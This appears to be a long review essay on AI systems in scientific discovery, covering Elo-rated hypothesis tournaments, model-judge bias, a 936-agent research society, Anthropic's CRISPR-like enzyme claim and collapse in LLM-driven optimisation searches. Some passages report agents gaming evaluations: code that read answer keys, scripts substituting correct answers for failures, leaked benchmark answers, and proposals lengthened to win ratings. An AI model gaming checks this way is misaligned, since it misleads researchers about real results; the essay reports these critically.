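Suppose a new idea with a rating of 1200 meets one with 1400. The exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the new idea should win about 1/4.16 of such matches, or 24 per cent. After the match, the system changes A's rating by

K × (result − E)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. With K = 32, a common value in chess, an upset gives the new idea 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. It rises to 1224 and its opponent falls to 1376. Had it lost as expected, it would have dropped only about 8 points. If the ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel out over many matches.

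The system compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns, partly because the order in which ideas are presented can affect a model judge's decision. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison. The system is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new ones and to those near the top, where a ranking mistake would do the most harm.

### What a rising rating shows

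Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that hypotheses written late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. On 15 harder goals set by seven biomedical experts, its hypotheses' ratings ended above those of the experts' own best guesses and of several other language models, and were still rising when the runs ended. When the system started from an expert's best guess, it raised that guess's rating too.

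These results show that the judge preferred the later ideas, which is useful to know only if the judge tends to prefer better ideas. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but the judge picks the longer one 76 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the longer one's rating will settle about 200 points higher. The meta-review agent then reports to the proposers which features tend to win, so they can write longer proposals and raise their ratings without improving the science. Gottweis and colleagues themselves warn that the ratings may favour qualities that do not match accuracy or scientists' preferences.

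Another problem with the comparison with experts and other models is that Gemini both wrote and judged the co-scientist's hypotheses. The system had refined its entries for this judge over many rounds, while the experts had written down what they thought.

A rating also has no meaning outside its own tournament. The winner of each match takes points from the loser, so adding fifty weak ideas rated 1200 gives the strong ideas more points to win, and the top idea's rating can rise even if the idea hasn't changed.

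To check the ratings against known answers, the researchers gave the system questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They treated each question as a research goal, sorted the system's answers into bands of 50 rating points and counted how many were right in each band. Answers with higher ratings were right more often. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4 per cent of the time.

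This is good evidence that the tournament can often recognise a correct answer. But an exam question has one correct answer, which follows from existing knowledge, whereas a new hypothesis may be false even if it is well argued and consistent with everything in the literature.

### From the tournament to the laboratory

Three sets of laboratory experiments tested the system's ideas directly. In the first, the scientist set the goal of finding existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system's suggestions included binimetinib and pacritinib, which already had some supporting evidence, and others with none, such as KIRA6. Experts chose which of the suggested drugs to test on leukaemia cells. Several slowed the cells' growth in more than one cell line, at concentrations that patients could plausibly receive.

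The second goal was to find new targets for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system proposed three targets among the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at the proposed targets reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish.

The third case was a question that a research group had already answered in unpublished work. It concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by building their own virus-like shells and that turn up in surprisingly many species. After two days, the co-scientist proposed that these shells can attach to the tails of many different viruses, which would let the DNA enter many different hosts. The group had reached the same conclusion after about ten years of work.

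The system took two days to produce the hypothesis and rank it highly enough for someone to notice. That is impressive, but the group's ten years included the experiments that showed the idea was right, and the group had also worked out which question was worth asking.

None of the three cases gives a success rate for the tournament. Experts guided all three and decided which experiments came first, so the results depend on their judgement as well as on the system. A better way to check the ranking would be to test ideas from the top, middle and bottom of the list in the laboratory without telling anyone their rank. If low-rated drugs killed leukaemia cells as often as high-rated ones, the tournament would not have helped to pick effective drugs.

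The journal version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), it also covers combinations of leukaemia drugs, and its authors stress that the treatments would need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system now uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses rather than write them. Its agents check claims against papers and against databases of molecules and proteins. These checks may make the judge less likely to accept false claims, but they can only catch conflicts with what is already known.

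*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day. The research organisation FutureHouse built Robin, which uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposes hypotheses and takes in laboratory data, so experimental results can change what it suggests next. Robin proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, that nobody had suggested for the disease before. It then recommended follow-up studies of how the treatment might work. Nature Asia reports that these studies pointed to new drug targets.

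### Do judges pick the ideas that work?

Experts can also misjudge an idea that no one has carried out yet. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas about language models, some written by experts and some by a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

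Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers rated the model's higher than the human ones. Afterwards, ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness, and the model's lead disappeared. The study's 43 projects are too few to measure the size of the difference precisely, but the result suggests that a language model is particularly good at writing proposals that sound promising. That is a serious weakness in a loop that selects ideas by reading proposals. The reviewers were people, so replacing a model judge with a human one would not solve the problem.

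Model judges have biases of their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models gave their own summaries of news articles higher scores than human raters thought they deserved. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. The size of the effect may be different for newer models judging hypotheses, which are much more complex than summaries. Still, the finding is a good reason to discount any comparison in which one of the competitors is also the judge.

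### What 936 agents found when they reviewed each other

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues from November 2026, reports a much larger test of agents as reviewers. In it, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories did research for twelve weeks. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) summarises the results as good checking and few new ideas.

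Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so a reviewer could usually rerun the code. When agents did that, their checking was reliable: they recomputed the main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

Agents that read only the text did much worse. The journal tested them on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions. They identified the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The corrected drafts mentioned the limitation openly, and the agents could not tell this from a flaw that the author had hidden. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection from such an agent raises the probability that a particular draft is flawed from 50 to 52 per cent.

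When the reviewers ran out of credit and stopped working, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting papers instead and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own paper and found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

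Written reviews can still supply tests to run. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The reviewers had some sense of which problems mattered, but only the scripts could show which criticisms were right. The 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each, so it makes sense to collect many criticisms and test them with code.

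The agents were weakest at interpreting results, which running the code cannot settle. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that no effect existed. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many of the agents ran on the same family of models, so the reviewers often had the same blind spots as the authors.

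The evidence that the agents had few new ideas comes from two comparisons. In one, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints, without knowing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The gaps in novelty and significance are small, and the judges read only the text, a method that had failed elsewhere in the study. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating results.

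The other comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), shows a much bigger gap. Of 166 human papers, 90 per cent introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' 125 studies. And 76 per cent of the human papers offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, against 11 per cent of the agents' studies. But all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, which tend to reject papers without a new method or a better result, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. Maier also reports that the agents gave failed hypotheses as much credit as successful ones, which would further lower their rate of improvements. The true gap is probably smaller, though selection alone is not a convincing explanation for a difference as wide as 90 against 20.

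Reviewing can also become the slowest step. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make real, correct, useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, so they released the output unedited. A computer can check the formal proofs, but someone still has to decide whether the theorems are valuable.

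### When each test takes weeks

Agents can't rerun an experiment on living cells the way they rerun code. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback in biology as sparse, delayed and noisy. A laboratory can test only a small share of the ideas a model can write.

The number of right hypotheses a laboratory finds therefore depends heavily on the judge that decides which ones reach it. Suppose a system has 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them are right, and the laboratory can test ten. Ten picked at random would include 0.5 right ones on average. If a judge first rejects 80 per cent of the wrong hypotheses and 20 per cent of the right ones, 40 right ones remain among 230, and ten picked at random from those would include 1.7 on average. With the error rates of the text-only reviewers, which objected to 11 of 16 broken papers and 10 of 16 sound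 ones, the average would be only 0.6.

A good judge also makes positive experimental results more trustworthy. If an experiment is right 90 per cent of the time, a positive result for a hypothesis picked at random has only a 32 per cent chance of being true, because the many wrong hypotheses produce false positives. If the better judge picks the hypothesis, the chance rises to 65 per cent. That is still low enough to make repeating the experiment worthwhile, which uses more of the budget.

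Laboratory tests can be used to judge ideas when the question is simple, as in protein design. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and a laboratory can measure whether it sticks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports, citing Anthropic, that some of Claude's binders held their targets several times more tightly than any published before. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so Anthropic did not have to judge its own work.

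Anthropic puts the usual success rate in the field at 10 to 15 per cent, a figure The Next Web also reports. At 10 per cent, twenty designs would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that works. But if the model produces no useful idea for a target, a hundred designs might all fail. Models can speed up the analysis of results, but making and testing the proteins still takes weeks. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 took about 20 minutes to analyse a contract laboratory's raw data on chemical compounds, and put the purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 per cent.

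### A robot that studies yeast

A laboratory can shorten the wait by letting machines run the experiments. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers have connected language models to Eve, a robot originally built to look for drugs. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how the system starts from what biologists already know about brewer's yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. The system picks a question, recommends an experiment, evaluates the outcome and uses it to revise its hypotheses. A separate automated reasoning program works alongside the language models, so the system does not have to rely on their output alone.

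In the yeast system, each result can influence the next question, so even a failed experiment is useful if it rules something out. In the co-scientist's early work on leukaemia, by contrast, the laboratory tested ideas only at the end, from a list that people had shortened. The yeast system's approach works best with an organism like yeast, which grows quickly, is easy for a robot to handle and has been studied so much that the system has plenty of knowledge to reason from. Ross King, who led the work and built Eve's predecessor, Adam, expects such systems to take over routine cycles of hypothesis and testing while people set the priorities. The university's announcement does not give the number of hypotheses that failed, which is needed to judge how well the system chooses its experiments.

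Google has also begun to connect its co-scientist to physical equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) linked it to a partly automated chemical reactor and had it design a safer way to make MXenes, materials that form sheets a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material whose structure is similar to that of MXenes in important ways, which is encouraging, but more work is needed.

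### The enzyme that 950 agents noticed

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that, by its account, Claude had made with only high-level direction from people, and the agents had no score to optimize. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software for searching DNA databases looks for features someone has listed in advance, so it misses oddities not on the list. Human experts can notice these, but they cannot read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could notice such oddities as an expert would.

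Scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and sent the scientists 19 reports.

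The best-known result came from a side investigation. An agent was looking at the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, found in viruses that infect bacteria, when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether known systems or published papers contained anything similar. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool, but it lacks CRISPR's cutting genes.

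Anthropic's scientists then took over and found in the laboratory that the cell copies the row of repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. In published data from one virus, these pieces made up up to 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function, though nobody knows what it is. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that there is no evidence of gene editing.

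### Was it the AI's discovery?

The announcement annoyed some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. By that standard, nobody has made the discovery yet. Others were more positive, including Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who called the work "genuinely intriguing".

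A second objection concerns how much people contributed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, but Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, the database and the tools, and decided which finding to take into the laboratory. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein told reporters that such systems are very good at routine work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Both descriptions can be accurate. The agents noticed the repeats without being told to look for them, and that was the step Yoon and colleagues had set out to test. But people chose a promising place to look, which was also part of the discovery.

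The most serious objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, who said that his unpublished doctoral work described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude heavily while writing his dissertation, and he kept drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also covers his claim. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the company suggests. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from his conversations. Mestre has stopped using Claude.

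In the cf-PICI case, Google treated a match with unpublished human work as evidence that its system could reason like an expert. Here a similar match has raised doubts, because Mestre's material was on Anthropic's servers. If none of it reached the model or the team, the overlap supports the claim that the agents can spot what a specialist would, although Mestre would have seen it first. If some of it did, the experiment shows very little about what the agents can find by themselves. Outsiders can't yet tell which happened, because Mestre's work is unpublished and only Anthropic knows what went into training its model.

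## Why do the searches settle on a few ideas?

The 936 agents that reviewed one another's work were good at checking results but had few new ideas, and the agents in Anthropic's August study mostly refined methods that were already popular. Loops that follow an automatic score also often improve quickly, settle on one approach and use the rest of the budget on variations of it.

Settling on a few ideas is easy to miss because a search can keep producing new candidates long after it stops producing new ideas. In the five-circle problem, a search could leave the small circle in a corner and shift the other four around for thousands of rounds, and every candidate would be new. Narrowing can also be the right choice. Once a search has put the small circle in the middle, there is little reason to try the corners again.

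### How to recognise a stuck search

*An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to tell these cases apart. The paper calls the design idea behind a family of candidates a *principle*. In drug design, a principle might be a scaffold, the core ring structure that many molecules share while their attached groups vary. *Principle-level collapse* means that a search is stuck on a few principles, even if its candidates are still changing.

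A run shows strong support for collapse if it meets three conditions:

- its best result is much worse than a known solution
- its best candidates rest on only a few principles
- its score has almost stopped improving with at least 30 per cent of the budget left

A run that has a large gap but meets only one of the other two conditions usually counts as limited support. If the gap is not large, a run does not count as collapsed, however narrow it is.

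The researchers measure narrowing with the effective count,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the best candidates that use principle i. If 50 molecules divide evenly between two scaffolds, the effective count is 2. If 49 have one scaffold and the last has another, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02. The sum is then 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.098, and e^0.098 is about 1.10, so the 50 molecules count as 1.1 scaffolds. This is the entropy from Anthropic's studies on a more intuitive scale. An entropy of 1.58 bits is an effective count of 3, and the 0.4 bits that the August teams ended up near is about 1.3.

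The study covers three kinds of problem. For the network task, the search picks five members of a network, and their average state should track the average of the whole network in a simulation. The kernels are small programs that each carry out one step of running a language model on a graphics processor.

| | Molecules | Residence-hall network | GPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | do well on five chemical properties | pick 5 of 217 members | run as fast as possible |
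| Attempts per run | 5,000 | 10,850 | 200 |
| Known solution | a molecule scoring 4.699 out of 5 | a published set of five | an expert-written program |
| Large gap | score below 4.3 | at least twice the error | at least twice the running time |
| Narrow | at most 3 effective scaffolds in the best 50 | at most about 32 effective members in the best 50 sets | at most 2 effective approaches in the fastest 10 |
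| Strong support | 23 runs | 13 runs | 53 runs |
| Limited support | 13 runs | 6 runs | 18 runs |
| Not established | 4 runs | 6 runs | 25 runs |

Of the 161 runs, 55.3 per cent showed strong support for collapse, and 78.3 per cent showed at least limited support.

Those figures may not carry over to other systems. ExLLM, an evolutionary system that several of the researchers had built earlier, accounts for 127 of the 161 runs. For molecules and the network, the known solution was the best of 100 earlier runs, so a single run can easily fall short of it through bad luck. The figures also depend on the thresholds. Of the 82 ExLLM runs on kernels, 49 showed strong support, but that number falls from 55 to 36 as the required share of unspent budget rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

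The model made a large difference to how often the searches showed signs of collapse. On the kernels, 17 of 20 ExLLM runs with GPT-5.4 showed strong evidence of collapse, compared with 6 of 20 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 also beat the expert program, on average, on one of the four kernels.

### New candidates, old ideas

Counting distinct candidates would have missed the problem. With the older model GPT-4o, about five in six molecules were new, but in all five runs the ten best shared a single scaffold. On the kernels, three of the four main models were still writing quite varied code at the end, but the ten fastest programs amounted to little more than one effective approach.

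The effective count can also overstate how varied a search is. PiEvo, a system that keeps an explicit list of principles, ended its molecule runs with about 31 effective scaffolds. But in one of those runs, 90 per cent of the last 1,000 attempts used the same strategy, building molecules around a large ring. That run had stalled at 3.898 with about three quarters of its budget left. The effective count depends on how attempts are labelled, and labelling them by scaffold hid the repeated strategy.

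Ran and colleagues also tested two tasks on which narrowing did no harm, and excluded them from the 161 runs. One used a network of 62 members, small enough to check every possible choice of four. The searches narrowed sharply, but every system's average error was within 5 per cent of the best possible. The other task used a simpler kernel. All 25 ExLLM runs produced a program that took less than half as long as the expert's, even though 24 of them had settled on at most two effective approaches.

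### What the model brings with it

The model itself causes part of the narrowing. A classical search method updates its representation of the problem after every test. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a search, so a test result changes the model's input but not how the model processes it. Parallel agents or islands that use the same model also start out favouring the same ideas.

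In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), Redko, Ivanova and colleagues tested this by giving models 50 attempts to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The models saw only the limits of the search area, their earlier guesses and the results. In a related test that began with ten random points, the next guess always fell close to the best point so far. Telling the models to act like a statistical method that also explores uncertain regions made no difference.

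How much this greediness harms the results depends on the problem. On average, the three models beat CMA-ES, a classical evolutionary method, on 82 of 100 functions with many low points, where almost any promising valley is good enough. They lost on 60 of 100 problems based on physics, which have isolated best points, and on 35 of 48 standard test problems in five dimensions. On the physics problems, the models covered 22 per cent of the search area, while CMA-ES covered 71 per cent. A hybrid in which the model could override CMA-ES's suggestions beat the model alone on 67 of the physics problems, but on only 19 of the functions with many low points.

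The models also defaulted to generic settings when writing kernels. They used much the same settings for unusual input sizes as for common ones, even when the prompt stated the size. On unusual sizes, a classical tuning program beat the language model on about 70 per cent of the kernels.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that when a model edited programs repeatedly, most chains of edits stopped producing new programs within 50 to 100 steps, often because they had begun to alternate between two versions. This effect was stronger in smaller models and in those without reasoning. Selecting for high scores might help a search break out of such a cycle, but how selection interacts with the model's tendencies is still an open question.

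### How an early lead grows

Selection can also narrow the search further. Most harnesses pick parents by score, so an idea that does well early produces more offspring, which fill the archive and later prompts. Suppose two ideas, A and B, start out equally common, but candidates built on A become parents twice as often as those built on B. If nothing else changes, A is twice as common after one round and 32 times as common after five, which leaves B with 3 per cent of the candidates. This can happen even if B would have scored higher than A with more work.

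Written notes can have the same effect. ExLLM carries a summary of its experience from round to round. On the residence-hall network, GPT-5.4's notes included the rule "keep 143 fixed", where 143 is a member of the network, and Claude Sonnet 5's notes listed banned members. Once a rule like that is in the prompt, the search gathers little evidence that could overturn it.

A better idea is especially vulnerable when it first appears, because its first version is competing with a refined version of something else. Ran and colleagues looked at 186 occasions on which a kernel search tried an approach that was new to that run:

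| First program using the new approach | Occasions | Median number of later attempts | Never tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| more than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern was almost the same among approaches that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so late arrival does not explain it. This doesn't prove that a poor start causes the search to abandon good ideas, since many slow approaches should be dropped. But the experts' approach appeared on 18 of these occasions. It started out slower than the best program so far on 16 of them, and on 11 of the 18 it went on to produce the run's fastest program. In one run, its first version took almost four times as long as the best program so far, but after 63 more attempts it was a third faster than the expert program. In another, the first version took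 less than twice as long as the best so far, but the search made only one more attempt, and the approach never reached a tenth of the experts' speed.

PiEvo guards against this sort of neglect by revising its principles when results are unexpected. But when an idea reliably gives poor results, those results are expected and don't trigger a revision. In the molecule runs, PiEvo generated or revised principles 3.8 times on average in the first 1,000 attempts after its warm-up, and only once in the last 1,000.

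### Adding variety

The obvious remedy is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on the molecule task. They applied each one from the start of a run, so they tested whether variety prevents collapse, not whether it can rescue a stuck search. In the table, *temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Change | Runs with strong support for collapse | Average best score | Effective scaffolds at the end |
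|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 4.03 | 1.9 |
| Some proposals written without a parent | 14 of 20 | 4.05 | 2.4 |
| Higher temperature | 8 of 15 | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Web search | 9 of 20 | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| Two models | 4 of 5 | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| MCCE, which combines several models and trains during the search | 0 of 5 | 4.29 | 1.7 |

The researchers call the benefits "limited and inconsistent". That is fair for the scores, since only 9 of the 65 runs with added variety reached 4.3, and only 4 passed 4.6. But it understates how much web search helps to avoid collapse, because strong cases of collapse fell from 16 of 20 to 9 of 20. The result for combining GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o alone averaged 4.19, so the second model seems to have added nothing. MCCE did best, and its runs kept improving until they had used 85 per cent of the budget on average, but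 even its best molecules ended up concentrated on one or two scaffolds.

### Telling the search a better idea

Another remedy is to name a better principle. The researchers wrote hints based on the known solutions, such as a type of molecule to explore, without revealing a solution. This would be impossible for an open problem, but it shows whether a search is limited only by a missing idea.

The hint helped only some models on each task. When it arrived 40 per cent of the way through the molecule task, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average rose from 4.00 to 4.699, equal to the known solution's score, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than without it. Giving the hint from the start helped GPT-5.4 reach 4.26, but Qwen3.5 still gained nothing. On the residence-hall network, the hint reduced the average error by 53 per cent for Qwen3.5, 33 per cent for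 DeepSeek and 27 per cent for GPT-5.4, while Sonnet did not improve.

Hints that named the experts' strategy did little to improve the kernels. When the hint came after a search had narrowed, 13 of 41 runs improved, 9 got worse and the rest hardly changed. When it was given from the start, 14 of 46 runs improved and 21 got worse. A vague warning that searches on this problem tend to settle too early, with advice to try a fundamentally different design, worked better. Given from the start, it improved 28 of 48 runs, made 12 worse and increased speed by 17 per cent on average. Models given detailed hints often adopted the experts' approach but still had to write a fast program with it. The vague warning may have worked better because the model could choose an approach that it could implement well, much as vague directions seem to have helped Anthropic's April agents.

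### Islands that become copies of one another

Separate islands are supposed to protect a weak but promising idea until it has had time to improve. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) describe a system similar to AlphaEvolve that they built for problems in cosmology. In several early runs, however, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs.

Migration is one likely reason. By default, MadEvolve has five islands in a ring, and every five generations it copies the best tenth of each island's programs to a neighbour. A program that is copied in every migration can therefore reach all five islands within 20 generations, while a full run lasts hundreds. Li and colleagues adjusted how often programs migrate and how many do, how freely the harness tries different models, and how often the model rewrites a whole program instead of editing it. They found that they could detect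 the problem in runs of 30 to 50 generations, before starting a full run.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking the model to "improve" the program mostly produced small refinements, while asking for radical new approaches led to new kinds of solution sooner. Specific suggestions about what to change were counterproductive. These observations come from the team's practical experience, not from a controlled experiment, but they agree with the results for vague warnings on kernels.

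Even with these adjustments, the starting point strongly influenced what the search found. One task was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. Starting from a standard method, the search raised the correlation with the true answer from 0.752 to 0.924 in 1,165 generations. It never found iterative reconstruction, a well-known method that scores 0.933. A second search that started from iterative reconstruction reached 0.959 in fewer than 400 generations.

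### Parallel tempering

If islands exchange programs too often, they become identical, and if they never do, each has to make progress alone with a fraction of the budget. EvoDiverse, which Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, introduced, controls the exchange with a method from physics called parallel tempering. It runs a "cold" population that selects strictly by score and a "hot" one that is more tolerant of low scores. From time to time, the harness picks a candidate from each population and swaps them with probability

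min(1, e^(−c × (h_hot − h_cold)))

where h_hot and h_cold are the errors of the two candidates, and c is a positive number that depends on how much stricter the cold population is. If the hot candidate is better, the swap always goes ahead. If c is 10 and the hot candidate's error is 0.1 higher, the chance is 37 per cent, and if it is 0.3 higher, the chance is 5 per cent. The harness adjusts c during the run to keep a steady share of swaps going ahead, for example 30 to 50 per cent. Ordinary migration could let strong candidates take over the hot population, while most of the weak ones sent to the cold population would be thrown out at once.

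In a test with 26 circles in a square and 1,000 evaluations, EvoDiverse reached 2.546. A single population reached 2.499, two populations with frequent migration 2.425, and two isolated populations 2.411. Frequent migration made the two populations nearly identical and gave the lowest diversity. The isolated populations stayed varied, but only one contributed to the best candidates. All four results are well below the record of 2.636, so this is evidence only about short searches.

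The results for molecules were mixed. On one drug target, the ten best molecules that were sufficiently different from one another had an average score of 0.74 with EvoDiverse and 0.66 with a single population. On another, both methods scored 0.82, and two isolated populations scored 0.85. Raising the model's temperature in a single population lowered the score on both targets, to 0.59 and 0.70. But EvoDiverse had the best accuracy in all four fields when the task was to find equations that fit scientific data. In biology, its accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.10 for the alternatives. Wang and colleagues point out that every extra population leaves fewer evaluations for the others, so the method may need tuning for each task.

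### Reading the literature

A search can also bring in ideas from outside the model. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepEvolve, which adds a research step to each round. One agent plans questions, another searches the web for answers, and a third writes a proposal with an outline of the code. A coding agent then implements the proposal and a debugging agent fixes errors.

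In predicting drug side effects, evolution without the research step raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program came in the first generation, and later ones only refined the same idea. DeepEvolve, which includes the research step, reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. On a task of packing 26 to 32 circles, the average sum of radii was 2.981 with research and 2.735 without. Some of the gain may come from debugging, which raised the share of drug-task programs that ran from 65 to 100 per cent.

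DeepEvolve improved the starting program on all nine of its tasks, but by only 0.4 per cent on two of them. For one, an equation from fluid dynamics, the starting method was already close to the best known. For the other, predicting how quickly RNA vaccines degrade, many new programs ran over the 30-minute limit. Reading published work seems to help most when it contains a useful method that the model would not have suggested on its own. That may be why web search did less for the best scores in the molecule study, where the aim was a new molecule and no paper contained the answer.

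### Evolution and reinforcement learning

The two main ways of learning from scores can narrow a search very differently. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) compared them on two problems in training language models. The team includes all three researchers who had found that models' ideas lost their lead once people carried them out. This time, an automated system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment.

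In the evolutionary search, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas in each of ten rounds. After the first round, half of the ideas combined earlier successes and half had to be completely new, with the share of new ones shrinking over time. The best idea for teaching a small model mathematics raised its accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent reached by the best student in a Stanford course. The best idea for training a language model from scratch cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was 2.1. On the mathematics task, the ideas that ran successfully averaged only 44 to 47 per cent, below the starting method. The ideas stayed fairly varied, with 59 to 96 per cent of each model's ideas changing the algorithm and not just its settings. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early.

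Over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent, counting failed ideas as zero, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of those in the last. One swapped a standard component for a similar one, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model.

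The scoring partly explains this collapse. An idea scored zero if its code failed, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to use shorter reasoning and propose easier ideas. Si and colleagues tried showing it earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but they saw no clear gains in the early rounds and stopped. Their comparison isn't a clean test of training against evolution, because they trained the smaller Qwen3-30B and used stronger models for evolution. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of training, such as TTT-Discover's, which gives the best attempts extra weight.

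### When narrowing is efficient

There is good evidence that a search should narrow. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* tracked 15 models on 8 tasks, covering about 72,000 candidates. The best models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region, while weaker ones kept jumping between distant ideas. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score, and novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the search was already concentrated. Beck and colleagues' success with keeping only the best program also supports narrowing, as does Anthropic's August study, which found no link between breadth and results.

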